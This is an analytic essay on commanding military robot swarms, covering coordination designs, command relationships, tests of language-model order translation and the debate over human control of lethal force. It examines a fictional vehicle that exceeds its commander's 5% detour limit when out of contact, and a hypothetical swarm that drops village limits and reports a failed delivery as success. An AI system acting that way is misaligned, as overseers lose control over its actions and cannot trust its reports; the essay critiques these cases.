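An officer who sends one order to a hundred robots relies on the swarm's software to turn it into a hundred jobs. The design of that software affects how much the officer can direct and how much an investigator can find out later. A swarm belongs to one service but may be working for another, and it may come from an ally with its own rules, so several commanders may have a claim on it.

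### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) lists four ways to coordinate a swarm, from the most centralised to the least. Suppose an officer orders an air swarm to survey the roads in the northern half of a district.

With a central controller, every drone reports to one machine, which assigns each drone a road. The controller is usually one of the robots in the swarm. The officer can direct the survey in detail because one machine holds the whole plan. But the reporting takes a lot of radio capacity, and losing the controller can cripple the swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a remedy in which another robot, such as the one with the lowest tail number, takes over, but only robots with the right equipment can do so. Decisions should be fairly easy to trace, since the controller's log can record the data it had and the orders it gave.

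In a hierarchy, the officer sends orders to several lead robots, each of which directs a squad. The officer can send one squad to a different road without disturbing the others, and losing one leader need not stop the other squads. Orders take longer to reach every robot as the group grows, so this design is thought to suit small groups best. An investigator would have to combine the logs of several leaders to reconstruct what happened.

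Under consensus, the drones divide the roads among themselves by voting or by auction. Each drone might bid according to its distance and remaining battery, and the best bid wins the road. The officer sets the task and perhaps the bidding rules, but doesn't pick the winner. Losing one drone doesn't stop the swarm, and the swarm can work over a weak network. But if the network splits in two, both halves may hold their own auctions and send drones down the same road. To explain why a particular drone flew over a village, an investigator would need the losing bids as well as the winning one.

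Emergent coordination can work without messages between drones. Each drone follows local rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbours, and the group's pattern arises from their reactions to one another, as in a flock of starlings. Jamming can't stop the drones coordinating this way, but it can stop the officer from reaching them. The officer can change the rules or set boundaries. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones released from an aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, they had to learn to ask for a "box" of airspace instead.

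Emergent decisions are probably the hardest to trace. A swarm might fly over a village even though every drone's log shows that it followed its rules correctly and there is no record of a decision to fly there.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked similar designs by predictability, human influence, speed, resilience and sophistication, but not by how easy their decisions are to trace. The rankings are based on expert judgement rather than tests. No design ranked best on every criterion, and in general the designs that best survive losses and jamming are harder to predict. A partial exception is a swarm whose officer selects from a library of pre-programmed behaviours, such as "search". It has no single point of failure and is fairly predictable, but it performs poorly in situations that nobody programmed for.

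Real swarms will probably mix these methods. Scharre suggests that the best swarm would plan centrally while it has the bandwidth and decentralise decisions when it doesn't. That is sensible engineering, but it makes the officer's job harder. An officer who could redirect individual drones at noon might only be able to set a boundary five minutes later, and would need to know that the swarm had switched.

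### Steering a swarm with a few guides

Another approach, shepherding, uses a few guiding machines to steer all the others. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (Long, Abbass and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem as guiding a swarm from one place to another and traces the idea to sheepdogs and sheep. The shepherd gives the dog a short command, the dog works out where to run, and the sheep move away from the dog while staying close to one another. In the example task force, an officer might direct three guide drones and leave the other 97 to respond to them.

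Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, compared two ways of controlling a herding robot in virtual reality. Twenty-four volunteers each had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen with one helper robot. In some trials they piloted the helper with a joystick. In others they pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop", and the software worked out the helper's path. On average they penned about 20 animals with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the buttons, at 9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale.

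The experiment supports giving a guide short commands instead of piloting it. It doesn't show that shepherding is better than giving orders to the swarm directly, because the simulated animals couldn't take orders, whereas a commander's own robots usually can. The software also knew where every animal was, which is an optimistic assumption for a storm or jamming.

Loosely grouped animals were harder to pen with either set of controls, and sometimes the flock broke up. Even one stray could distort the software's estimate of the flock's centre, so Yadav and colleagues changed the calculation to ignore groups of fewer than three. That is reasonable in a game, but a commander would still be responsible for two stray drones over a village. *Contextually Aware Intelligent Control Agents for Heterogeneous Swarms* (2022) discusses a further problem, which is that some members of a swarm may not respond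 to the guide at all.

If the guides lose contact with the officer, they can continue with their last command. If the swarm loses its guides, the other robots have only their local rules to follow. The guides' logs would show where the guides went, but investigators would have to use the robots' positions to infer why each of the others moved.

The Australian university UNSW advertises human-swarm systems that can "scale arbitrarily to any size" and let commanders verifiably take responsibility for large swarms. A test with 25 simulated animals is very far from confirming this sales claim for 3,000 robots.

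### Who may task a swarm, lend it or take it back?

Somebody also has to decide whose orders each swarm follows. American doctrine has three main relationships for this, and Joint Staff J7's *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a guide to organising joint task forces, explains how commanders use them:

- **Operational control** is the authority to organise and employ a force, assign its tasks and set its objectives. A land commander with operational control of an air swarm could divide it between two brigades.
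- **Tactical control** covers only the detailed direction of movements needed for a particular mission or task. The land commander could send the swarm to a certain road, but could not reorganise it.
- **Support** means that one commander helps another while keeping the force. The land commander would get road surveys from the swarm without taking it over.

According to the U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON*, when one combatant command temporarily attaches forces to another, the receiving commander normally gets operational control of them. Within a task force, the commander can choose any of the three. The service that owns the swarm remains responsible for its administration in every case.

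Under doctrine, two commanders may not hold the same command relationship over the same force at the same time. They may hold different ones, which can cause trouble during a handover.

Suppose at 06:00 the commander of the example force gives the land commander tactical control of Air Swarm 4 for 24 hours, to survey roads for the medicine deliveries, while the air commander keeps operational control. These authorities are formally distinct, but Joint Staff J7 often found that the lending and receiving commands understood tactical control differently. The receiving commander tends to treat the force as their own for the mission, while the lending command may believe it still assigns the missions and sets the priorities.

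At 10:00 a fishing boat goes missing. The air staff order 40 of the drones to the coast, and the land staff order all 100 to the northern road, so those 40 drones now have conflicting orders from two staffs. A helicopter crew in that position could call both headquarters, but the swarm does what its designers built it to do, which might be to obey the latest order. A central controller would at least receive both orders and could report the conflict. Without one, some drones might receive only the first order and others only the second, so the swarm would split in a way that neither staff intended.

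At 15:00 the wind becomes dangerously strong. The air staff assume the land staff will bring the swarm home, since the land staff have been directing it all day. The land staff assume flight safety is still the air force's job. Each commander has some authority over the swarm, but nobody uses it. Joint Staff J7 says the commander with tactical control is normally responsible for protecting the force, and advises the higher headquarters to put this in writing.

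The land commander might also have the authority but no way to use it. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, points out that the American services developed their networks separately, so F-35 fighters and Army units need intermediate equipment to exchange data. An order can transfer Air Swarm 4 to the land commander at 06:00 even if the land headquarters has no working link to it until noon.

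The written order should state who may assign tasks to the swarm, approve its plans, move it and receive its reports, and where to take disputes. Joint Staff J7 describes a task force that used the label "TACON (+)" for authority to task and position a force but not to reorganise it. Positioning is harder to distinguish from reorganising in a swarm than in a battalion, because a swarm's software may form and dissolve groups many times an hour. If the land commander sends 50 drones to each bank of a river, the air commander could reasonably call that either positioning or reorganising.

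The swarm's software could also enforce the handover by accepting tasks from only one headquarters at a time. Both headquarters should probably be able to recall the drones, however, because if only the land headquarters had that power and its link failed, nobody could stop the swarm. Sharing the power would occasionally lead to an unnecessary recall.

Taking the swarm back at 06:00 the next day needs as much care. If the land commander had told the drones to stay away from a village, that limit might lapse when the commander's authority ended, or it might remain in the software after everyone had forgotten the reason for it. The staff handing back the swarm should review every standing limit with the air staff and confirm that the drones have received any changes.

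For a short job, support may be safer because the controls never change hands. American air forces usually support a task force this way, which lets the regional air commander move aircraft quickly to where they are needed most. But the land commander could lose the surveys to a more urgent job elsewhere. If the two commanders disagreed, their common superior would have to decide. Joint Staff J7 says support is probably the most powerful of these relationships, but its evidence comes from forces led by people, not from swarms.

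### Allies with their own rules

A coalition adds another chain of command. Allied forces serve under the coalition's commander but also remain under their own government, which may restrict what they do. Such a restriction is called a **national caveat**. Joint Staff J7 advises commanders to expect caveats from every country, including the United States, and to learn their effects early in planning.

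Even basic command terms can differ between organizations. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that NATO and the United Nations had official definitions of operational control in 2015, while the European Union's glossary had none. Of the three, only NATO officially defined tactical control. An order to hand over "tactical control" may therefore need to be explained as well as translated.

Suppose three of the example force's ten air swarms belong to an ally whose government forbids any attack unless a person has approved the target. The task force commander can easily avoid assigning those swarms attacks that would break the rule. But because the robots share data, one of the ally's drones might report a vehicle that another country's swarm then attacks without a person's approval.

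The ally's drones would have helped to cause an attack that their government forbids its own forces to make, even though they attacked nothing themselves. Whether the caveat covers this depends on its wording. In a human headquarters, a liaison officer might notice the problem and hold back the report, but one swarm could pass it to another before anyone saw it. If the ally wants its caveat to cover such cases, it has to restrict the data as well as the drones.

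Automatic replacement causes a similar problem. If a drone is lost during an attack, an auction across several swarms might give its task to the nearest machine, which could belong to the ally. Joint Staff J7 describes coalitions in which the commander can direct allied forces locally but must ask their governments before reorganising them. Software that moves drones between national swarms could bypass that step in a second.

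The coalition could bar the ally's drones from certain auctions or limit them to road surveys in an area of their own. Separate areas are easier to check, since an officer can see on a map whether a drone has crossed a boundary. Either limit would reduce the flexibility gained by pooling the swarms, and neither would settle who is liable if a caveat failed.

### How loose should command be?

The methods that keep a swarm working when communications fail also leave less for people to direct. Hälterlein (2025) argues in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* that armed forces are adapting by accepting a looser form of command. A swarm's members react to one another without central direction, which helps the swarm adapt but also means that a small local change can have a large and unexpected effect on the group. Neither a person on the loop nor careful programming can remove all of that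 uncertainty.

In his account, armed forces then try to avoid governing the swarm too little or too much. With too little control, it may act against the mission, while too much removes the adaptability they wanted or even causes the behaviour they were trying to prevent. They therefore aim for what complexity scientists call the "edge of chaos" and accept some unpredictability within limits.

Hälterlein shows that this idea is older than today's robot swarms. In the 1990s Major John Schmitt, who led the revision of the US Marine Corps manual on command and control, said the aim was to keep an organisation of people "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'". But early advocates of military swarming still wanted some central direction. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the research organisation RAND insisted that someone must keep "topsight", an overall view of the situation.

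The documents support Hälterlein's claim about how American military thinkers describe command, but they can't show how forces would direct a swarm in practice. He uses "swarm" only for self-organising groups, so his argument is strongest for emergent coordination and weaker for groups that rely on a central controller or a fixed library of behaviours. An armed force that finds emergent behaviour too risky for a task can choose another design, though that design may be easier to disrupt.

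He wants to keep legal limits but objects to asking only whether the person or the machine was in control, because control of a swarm arises from both together. This fits the village example, where officers set the tasks and software chose the route. But he offers no rule a commander could use to judge how much unpredictability is too much.

The military reply is that people already work this way. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force engineer giving a personal view, points out that decentralised execution is already Air Force doctrine and wants designers to build swarms to match. Pilots who lose satellite navigation can follow a coastline, and they avoid the aircraft in front without being told. Drones with similar self-reliance could take an order that states the aim and carry it out together when communications fail. Enloe accepts that the result may be less precise.

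Scharre gives a human example from D-Day, when the airdrop over Normandy scattered Allied paratroopers and wrecked the detailed plans. Small groups fought on wherever they landed, and the Germans found them almost impossible to counter. Scharre suggests that simple guidance, such as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you", can work in these conditions.

A commander who gives that instruction to soldiers relies on them to know that it doesn't mean civilians or people who are surrendering. A machine that followed it literally would shoot farmers. The American definition of mission command, which McGiffin quotes, refers to trust, judgement and creativity, but Enloe's examples of self-reliance involve only navigation and avoiding collisions. The comparison with people is therefore a good argument for letting a swarm choose its own route, but a poor one for letting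 it choose whom to attack.

McGiffin, by contrast, expects technology to centralise command. He argues that commanders delegated largely because they were too far away to receive information and respond in time. With fast networks and software to analyse the data, a senior commander could make more decisions directly, and autonomous machines might replace some subordinate units.

That may be right for a few important decisions, but faster networks wouldn't give the example force's commander more time to direct thirty swarms. They would also be of little use to a swarm cut off by jamming, which would have only the limits and instructions it already held. Its commander would therefore have to decide beforehand what it may do alone.

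## Can a machine carry out a commander's intent?

Software can already turn many plainly worded orders into tasks for robots, and has often done so reliably in recent simulations. Carrying out a commander's intent is harder. The intent lets a human subordinate depart from the plan when following it would defeat its purpose, but it is much less clear that a machine can tell when to do that.

In the medicine deliveries, the commander wanted to keep the clinics open and told the drivers to go by road, travel in daylight and stay out of the villages. Most drivers carrying insulin would finish the trip if the sun set when they were ten minutes from the last clinic, because daylight was only a means of getting there safely. They would be much more reluctant to cut through a village, since that rule presumably protects the residents and not the delivery. The wording of the orders doesn't show this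 difference, so drivers rely on knowing what commanders usually worry about.

Australian doctrine calls this disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues quote its description of a "duty to exercise initiative". A driver who parked at sunset with the insulin still on board would have obeyed the order without carrying out the commander's intent.

### Two assessments of the same principles

In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) considered how far armed robots could operate under the US Army's version of mission command. He described mission command as "solely meant for human-to-human C2" (command and control) and judged its seven principles one at a time. Hepworth and colleagues reassessed six of them in 2026, leaving out competence, which Bunker had already accepted for machines. In the table, "partly" stands for Bunker's "yes and no".

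| Principle | What it asks of a subordinate | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Confidence in the commander, and the commander's in return | No | No |
| Shared understanding | The same picture of the problem, the purpose and the risks | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Acting for the sake of the purpose and end state | Partly | Yes |
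| Mission orders | Working out how to achieve a stated result | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Acting independently within the intent | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Weighing a risk and acting despite it | Yes | Yes |

Both assessments reject the idea of mutual trust between commander and machine. According to Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed Bunker's paper, Bunker sees trust as an emotion that grows out of shared experience. Hepworth and colleagues think that a commander can gain confidence in a vehicle but that the vehicle can't trust the commander. The lack of mutual trust also affects initiative. A human driver expects the commander's support after breaking a rule for a good reason and trouble after breaking it for a bad one. These expectations help keep initiative disciplined, and designers of a machine have to find some substitute for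 them.

Bunker's "yes and no" verdicts depend on how well people can define the problem. Viher argues that machines can partly imitate intent, orders and initiative when the problem is mathematically well defined, as in chess, Go and poker, but that their decisions fall behind people's as the situation becomes more complex. Viher also argues that machines can share an understanding of a mission's logic but not of its morality. The moral argument is less dated than the one about well-defined problems, because a commander can now give software an order in ordinary sentences.

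Hepworth and colleagues base their more favourable verdicts partly on recent advances in AI and a literature review, but mainly on a story they wrote about a fictional vehicle, which is not evidence that a real vehicle would behave as well. They also concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", so it is hard to see how they can justify a "yes" for shared understanding.

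They mean only that the machine would hold a working model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints, not that it would understand them as a person does. On that reading, the two assessments are closer than they appear in the table. According to both, a machine can handle whatever part of the intent people manage to write down, and they differ mostly on how large that part is.

Both also say that machines can accept risk, because machines can calculate it. But estimating a risk is different from deciding that the mission is worth it. Software might calculate that a route carries a 20% chance of a breakdown. Somebody still has to decide whether delivering a clinic's supplies justifies that risk, or give the software a rule for deciding.

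### Ways of writing intent down

One option is to write the intent as goals and constraints in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. For the medicine deliveries, it might look like this:

Always (no vehicle is in a village) and eventually (clinic 1 has a week's supplies) and eventually (clinic 2 has a week's supplies)

Software can check a proposed plan against such a formula before any vehicle moves. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* describes a system in which formulas set out the goals and rules, a language model proposes a sequence of subtasks that satisfies them, and a scheduler divides the subtasks among the robots. The operator only occasionally confirms or guides the plan.

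If the only open road runs through a village, however, no plan satisfies the formula, and the software needs priorities. Suppose the staff set a penalty of 100 points for entering a village and 10 points for every hour a clinic waits. Software that minimises the total will send the vehicles through the village only if the clinic would otherwise wait more than ten hours. This rule is clear and easy to inspect afterwards. But the staff set the penalties without knowing whether the streets will be empty or full of children, or whether the clinic will be short of insulin or bandages.

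Another option is to restrict the language people use to give orders. *JSwarm* (2022), by Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet, proposes a language for guiding swarms that borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. Sentences in the new language map directly onto instructions that software can process, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. But a commander can't express anything the language has no words for. Hepworth and colleagues call JSwarm an initial bridge between military phrasing and what a computer needs.

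They also suggest using an ontology, a formal description of the things in a mission and how they relate. Their ontology, Onto4MAT, can represent roles, decisions, constraints and the justifications for them. A shared ontology could ensure that the air swarm and the land swarm use the same definition of "village". Recording the justification is probably more valuable. If the entry for the village rule includes "to protect residents", software can use that reason when the rule obstructs the mission, although it still has to determine whether any residents are there.

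In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building the commander's preferences into the planning software. They argue that a person who only approves or vetoes the final strike gets involved too late, because algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets.

Their proposal sorts behaviour by how quickly it changes. The commander's intent and policy limits change slowly, while reactions to local events change fast. They write the system's activity at each frequency as A(f). A weighting function, W(f), preserves the slow parts and strengthens or weakens the fast ones to suit the situation. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), what the system actually does.

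Annett and Giordano are right that early choices matter, as the choice of route does in the village example. But sending forty vehicles down a village track is a fast reaction that breaks a slow rule, and they don't explain how the software would recognise the violation. They report no test. Their notation is also inconsistent, since the text defines S(f) as the resulting behaviour and the diagram's caption defines it as supervisory constraints.

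### Tests of plain-language orders

Language models offer the most direct way to turn a spoken order into a robot's task. In an early demonstration, *LLM2Swarm* (2024), a person told a swarm in ordinary words to deviate from its original task, and the software produced the commands. Researchers have since begun to count successes and failures.

Machines have done well at routine tasks in simulation. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that turns one instruction into a search by several drones. It located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions, but its developers have not yet compared it with a person planning the routes by hand. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), most of the language models tested completed simulated take-off, survey and return missions nearly every time. The developers judged success from flight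 evidence rather than the models' own reports. They do not rank the models because the main comparison had only five trials for each model and mission.

Much of the success seems to come from the software around the language model. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues report that their full system succeeded 94% of the time, matching expert manual control, while language models used directly succeeded 11% of the time. The experiment used three simulated drones and counted a run as a failure if it broke any mission constraint.

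Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, measured whether a model's output was usable at all. Their software turns an order into a behaviour tree, a branching plan of actions and conditions. A conventional program rejects any tree that is badly formed or contains an action outside a fixed list. On 50 test orders, with no examples in the prompt, none of one model's trees passed before extra training and 72% passed afterwards. With two examples in the prompt, 98% of the trained model's trees passed.

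When the software rejects a tree, it stops and returns an error, which is a fairly safe way to fail. But it can also accept a tree that is the wrong plan. For example, a tree that sends medicine to the wrong clinic would pass if every action in it were on the list.

In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing intent. They gave four small language models the same ten orders for a simulated checkpoint with four gates. For each order, the software looked up the three most relevant standing rules, and a model proposed a plan. The same model, with different instructions, then checked the plan.

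One order, to send everything to the east gate immediately, conflicted with a rule that every gate must keep at least one machine. Some models sent several machines east and left other gates uncovered. Strict scoring counted this as a failure, but the checking model's more lenient scoring could still count it as a success. The smallest model passed all ten orders on both scores, but ten orders are far too few to show that it is reliable.

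The strict score assumes that a standing rule always outranks a new order. A human subordinate would want to know why the commander wanted everything at the east gate. The commander might well mean it if attackers were breaking through there, but might also have forgotten the rule, in which case the subordinate should mention it. The subordinate can't tell which from the order alone, so the best response may be to ask.

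A better test of intent would change the facts after the order was given, so that following the order would defeat its purpose. Researchers could then compare the machine's choice with those of experienced officers given the same order.

### A detour of 7%

Hepworth and colleagues tell a story about a choice of this kind. A soldier needs immediate surgery, but air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander gives the job to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks the middle one, partly hidden by trees, and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The commander also tells it to "notify me with a recommendation" if leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time. The vehicle repeats the main points back and sets off.

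Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey, and reports the change. Then it meets a fallen tree, and the detour around it adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message hasn't been delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues consider this disciplined initiative. The commander wanted to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay, and waiting beside the tree would have served none of those aims. They say a commander would expect the same of a human driver. The difference between 5% and 7% is also small, at 72 seconds on a one-hour journey.

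A sceptic would say that the limit failed the first time it mattered. The slower speed never tested it. When the vehicle reached the limit, the commander was out of contact, and Hepworth and colleagues have the vehicle give itself more freedom to decide in response. An enemy who can jam the radio could then loosen the commander's limits at will. The later approval doesn't answer this objection, because the vehicle was already on the detour by then.

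The order's wording makes the case harder to judge. The order requires the vehicle to notify the commander, and the vehicle tried to, so it may not have violated the order as literally written. But a recommendation normally goes to someone who will decide, and the paper later describes 5% as an allowable limit and the detour as "originally unapproved". If the people who wrote the order treat it as both a reporting rule and a limit on authority, a machine is unlikely to work out which the commander meant.

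In the story, the detour was the right choice. But the story was written so that the detour was harmless and the commander agreed with it. Suppose the commander had picked 5% because friendly troops would soon be firing across the other track. A human driver might have heard about that at the morning briefing, while the vehicle would have only the number.

The commander could have removed much of the doubt by saying what to do if the vehicle got no reply: "If you can't reach me within two minutes, you may add up to 10%. Never enter a village. Beyond that, stop under cover and keep calling." The vehicle would then have had authority to take the 7% detour. Such instructions work for problems the commander can foresee, such as a blocked track or a lost signal. Intent matters most when a problem is unforeseen, and the vehicle would still have to guess what the commander wanted in those cases.

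### When one swarm instructs another

In the story, the commander speaks directly to the vehicle, but a commander of thirty swarms would often be several steps away from the robots doing the work. Hepworth and colleagues expect a machine that receives part of a mission to divide it up and delegate the pieces to other machines. They discuss this in only one sentence, but such delegation could change the meaning of an order a great deal.

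In the example force, the medicine order might travel like this:

| Step | Instruction | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Commander to Land Swarm 1 | Keep the clinics open. Go by road, in daylight, and stay out of the villages. Finish with a week's supplies in every clinic. | Nothing |
| Land Swarm 1 to Land Swarm 2 | Take 12 loads to the eastern clinic by 16:00. Use roads and avoid villages. | The reason for the delivery |
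| Land Swarm 2 to Air Swarm 4 | Take 12 loads to these coordinates by 16:00. | The clinic and the village rule |

Each step is reasonable. Land Swarm 2 finds the road blocked and requests help from the drones. Its software drops the instructions about roads and villages because they concern driving, so the drones fly low over two villages. The clinic moved its patients to a school that morning, but the drones leave the medicine outside the empty building and report success. A driver who knew the purpose of the delivery would have asked where the patients had gone.

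The same thing can happen inside a single swarm. *MacroSwarm* (2024), a framework for programming swarms, includes instructions for splitting a swarm into teams, which its developers describe as "multiple swarms with potentially different goals".

Numbers can drift as well. Suppose a delivery should take 100 minutes and each swarm may add 5% without reporting it. The first swarm adds five minutes and passes on 105 as the planned time. The second adds 5% to that, and the third adds 5% to the second's total. The delivery now takes almost 116 minutes, and no swarm reported the delay because none exceeded its limit. Measuring every delay against the original 100 minutes would prevent this.

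When software converts an order in several steps, testing one step alone shows little about whether the final result matches the order. Majeed and Majid's software restates an order twice, first in English and then as a behaviour tree, but they measured the two stages separately. Their figures don't show how often an order is still correct after both.

One advantage of machines over a human chain of command is that software can attach the commander's exact words to every task it passes on. Air Swarm 4 would then have received the village rule and the reason for the delivery. It might still interpret them differently from Land Swarm 1, and an ally's swarm might not be allowed to see the full order.

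Giving every swarm the full intent also gives each one a reason to depart from its task. If three swarms receive information that the patients have moved, all three might redirect their loads to the school and leave another clinic without supplies. Somebody has to coordinate these changes. Land Swarm 2 gave Air Swarm 4 its task, but it has no more information about the patients than the drones do. An officer who knows why the clinics need the medicine should decide whether to redirect it, and the drones need instructions for what to do if that officer doesn't answer.

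## Must a person approve each use of force, or can authority be given in advance?

Both answers have serious defenders, who disagree about attacks, especially about whether a person must still be able to intervene between the order and the strike. Both sides would let a delivery vehicle steer without a person approving every turn, and both would set limits on an armed swarm.

The stronger arguments are for requiring a person to approve each attack on people, at least with the machines and evidence now available. Authority given in advance is easier to defend for attacks on unoccupied military objects, provided it covers a small area for a short time. However, limits that look small for one swarm can add up across a force of thirty swarms.

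### Control over each attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that in 2013 called for such control "over individual attacks". Roff and Moyes (2016) developed the idea for diplomats in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control anything.

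If the second premise is right, an approval step is not enough. An officer who had only a few seconds to review each request would fail the test even if they approved every attack.

Definitions of meaningful human control vary, and diplomats now prefer other wording, but Hepworth and colleagues find four conditions that keep coming up:

- Operators have training and experience with the weapon, and it gives them clear and reliable information.
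- A person can change or stop what the system is doing, and has enough time to understand the situation first.
- Designers have tested the system thoroughly, and it behaves predictably.
- People answer for the system at every stage, from its design to its retirement.

An unsupervised weapon could meet three of these conditions. Officers can train with it, engineers can test it, and a state can name the people who answer for it. But nobody can intervene once it is on its way, so most of the dispute is about that condition.

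Roff and Moyes would accept timely intervention by "another system, process, or human", and they say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. A timer that switches a drone off after an hour might count as such a process, but it would leave the drone on for the full hour even if a school bus arrived after ten minutes.

How much intervention is enough depends partly on what human control is for. Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three purposes in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*: catching mistakes, keeping somebody responsible, and leaving decisions about people's lives to moral agents.

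Machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. In tests designed to fool it, image-recognition software has identified school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, which hardly any person would do. So even software that made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall might make some that a soldier would have caught. This is a good reason to have a person check the software's choice, but not to rely on the person alone, since software may catch some human mistakes too.

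Letting software choose targets can make it difficult to hold a commander responsible, because he may be able to say honestly that he neither intended nor foresaw what it attacked. That defence is much harder to make if a person chose the target.

The argument about moral agents concerns respect for the person under attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that even in war a decision to kill must acknowledge the other as a person. He says that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides whether its target should live or die. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that an algorithm is no more disrespectful to its target than a lion is to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that her view reduces killing to a check on whether the target is lawful.

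Artillery is a harder case for the dignity argument. A gunner who fires at a map reference may not know who is there either, yet few people conclude that all such fire is an affront to dignity. The argument is strongest when software picks out a particular person, and very weak when it picks out an incoming rocket.

### Five levels of control

Different weapons may need different degrees of control to serve these purposes. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

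1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets on the basis of its mission, with no further human involvement.

They would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions. Level 3 might be acceptable when planners have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed, and level 4 might be acceptable for defences against incoming shells and rockets.

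This default is stricter than requiring an officer to approve each attack. Approving or rejecting the software's choice is level 3 control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow only as an exception. They also want more human control over swarms than over most other weapons, because swarming can make behaviour harder to predict. In the example task force, officers would have to choose targets themselves for the groups that are hardest to direct in detail.

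One decision can cover several machines, however. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that if an operator identifies a line of tanks and fires several coordinated missiles at it, the attack is the operator's decision, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. By the same reasoning, an officer could make one decision to send 18 drones against one target.

### Command instead of control

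Hepworth and colleagues think that requiring a person to direct autonomous machines constantly defeats the purpose of their autonomy. A force also loses the speed it wanted from them if an opponent's machines don't wait for human direction.

Their more practical objection is that a person who must watch a system and be able to stop it needs a radio link to it, and an opponent will try to jam or break into that link. Relying more on live supervision therefore gives the opponent more to attack.

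They propose replacing it with meaningful human command, which would apply mission command to machines within set limits. Before deployment, the force tests and certifies the machine for a defined range of behaviour. Accountability then rests on the unit's training, procedures and chain of command instead of on one supervisor's power to press a stop button. This is closer to how armed forces already assign responsibility, since a general doesn't supervise every soldier.

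The objection about links is strong and applies to every scheme that needs live supervision, but it doesn't follow that an attack should go ahead without the link. A force could instead decide that some attacks should not happen when nobody can supervise them, and accept the military disadvantage.

Hepworth and colleagues make their case with the example of a vehicle that takes an unapproved detour while evacuating a wounded soldier. This example does not settle whether a person must approve each use of force, because the soldier stood to gain from the detour, while a person whom software has wrongly identified as a fighter has nothing to gain from a machine acting without approval.

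They also accept that people may not be able to predict what a machine will do in every circumstance, and aim to shape its choices through constraints and preferences. That may be good enough for finding a route, but for an attack it means giving up some predictability, another of the four conditions, as well as the power to intervene.

Researchers also disagree about whether the problem exists yet. Hepworth and colleagues say it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who apply the broader American definition of an autonomous weapon, name several, including Israel's Harpy NG, which can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars and attack them without further human action. The Harpy is simpler than the vehicle in the evacuation story, but a rule about unsupervised attacks has to cover it too.

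### Limits as a form of control

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Wood (2026) defends human control but argues that people can exercise it by setting limits before launch, even over weapons that are "off the loop", meaning that nobody can guide or override them afterwards. He calls a rule that requires direct control of every attack a "ban in disguise", because it would also outlaw missile defences that have to react faster than a person can.

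His everyday comparison is a thermostat. Someone sets it to 72°F in the morning, and it adjusts the heating for the rest of the day without further instructions. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition visits and finds the room too cold. The owner of the office forgot about the colleague, but nobody would say the thermostat was no longer under human control.

Limits on a weapon can work in a similar way. A drone with a range of five miles won't attack a city fifty miles away, and a drone that switches itself off after an hour won't attack anything the next day. If an anti-tank weapon can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers, its users can keep it away from building sites. Wood argues that people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but not necessarily in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

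He calls such a weapon "will-extending" if its users understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and to narrow the possible results. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, typically software that recommends targets to a person who gradually stops questioning them. That person approves every attack but decides almost nothing, whereas someone who spends a day setting limits for an unsupervised weapon may have thought about each limit.

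This point is awkward for anyone who wants a person to approve each attack. Roff and Moyes would agree with much of it, since they also reject having someone press a button without enough information. But they would give that person better information and time to act on it, while Wood would accept a decision made earlier.

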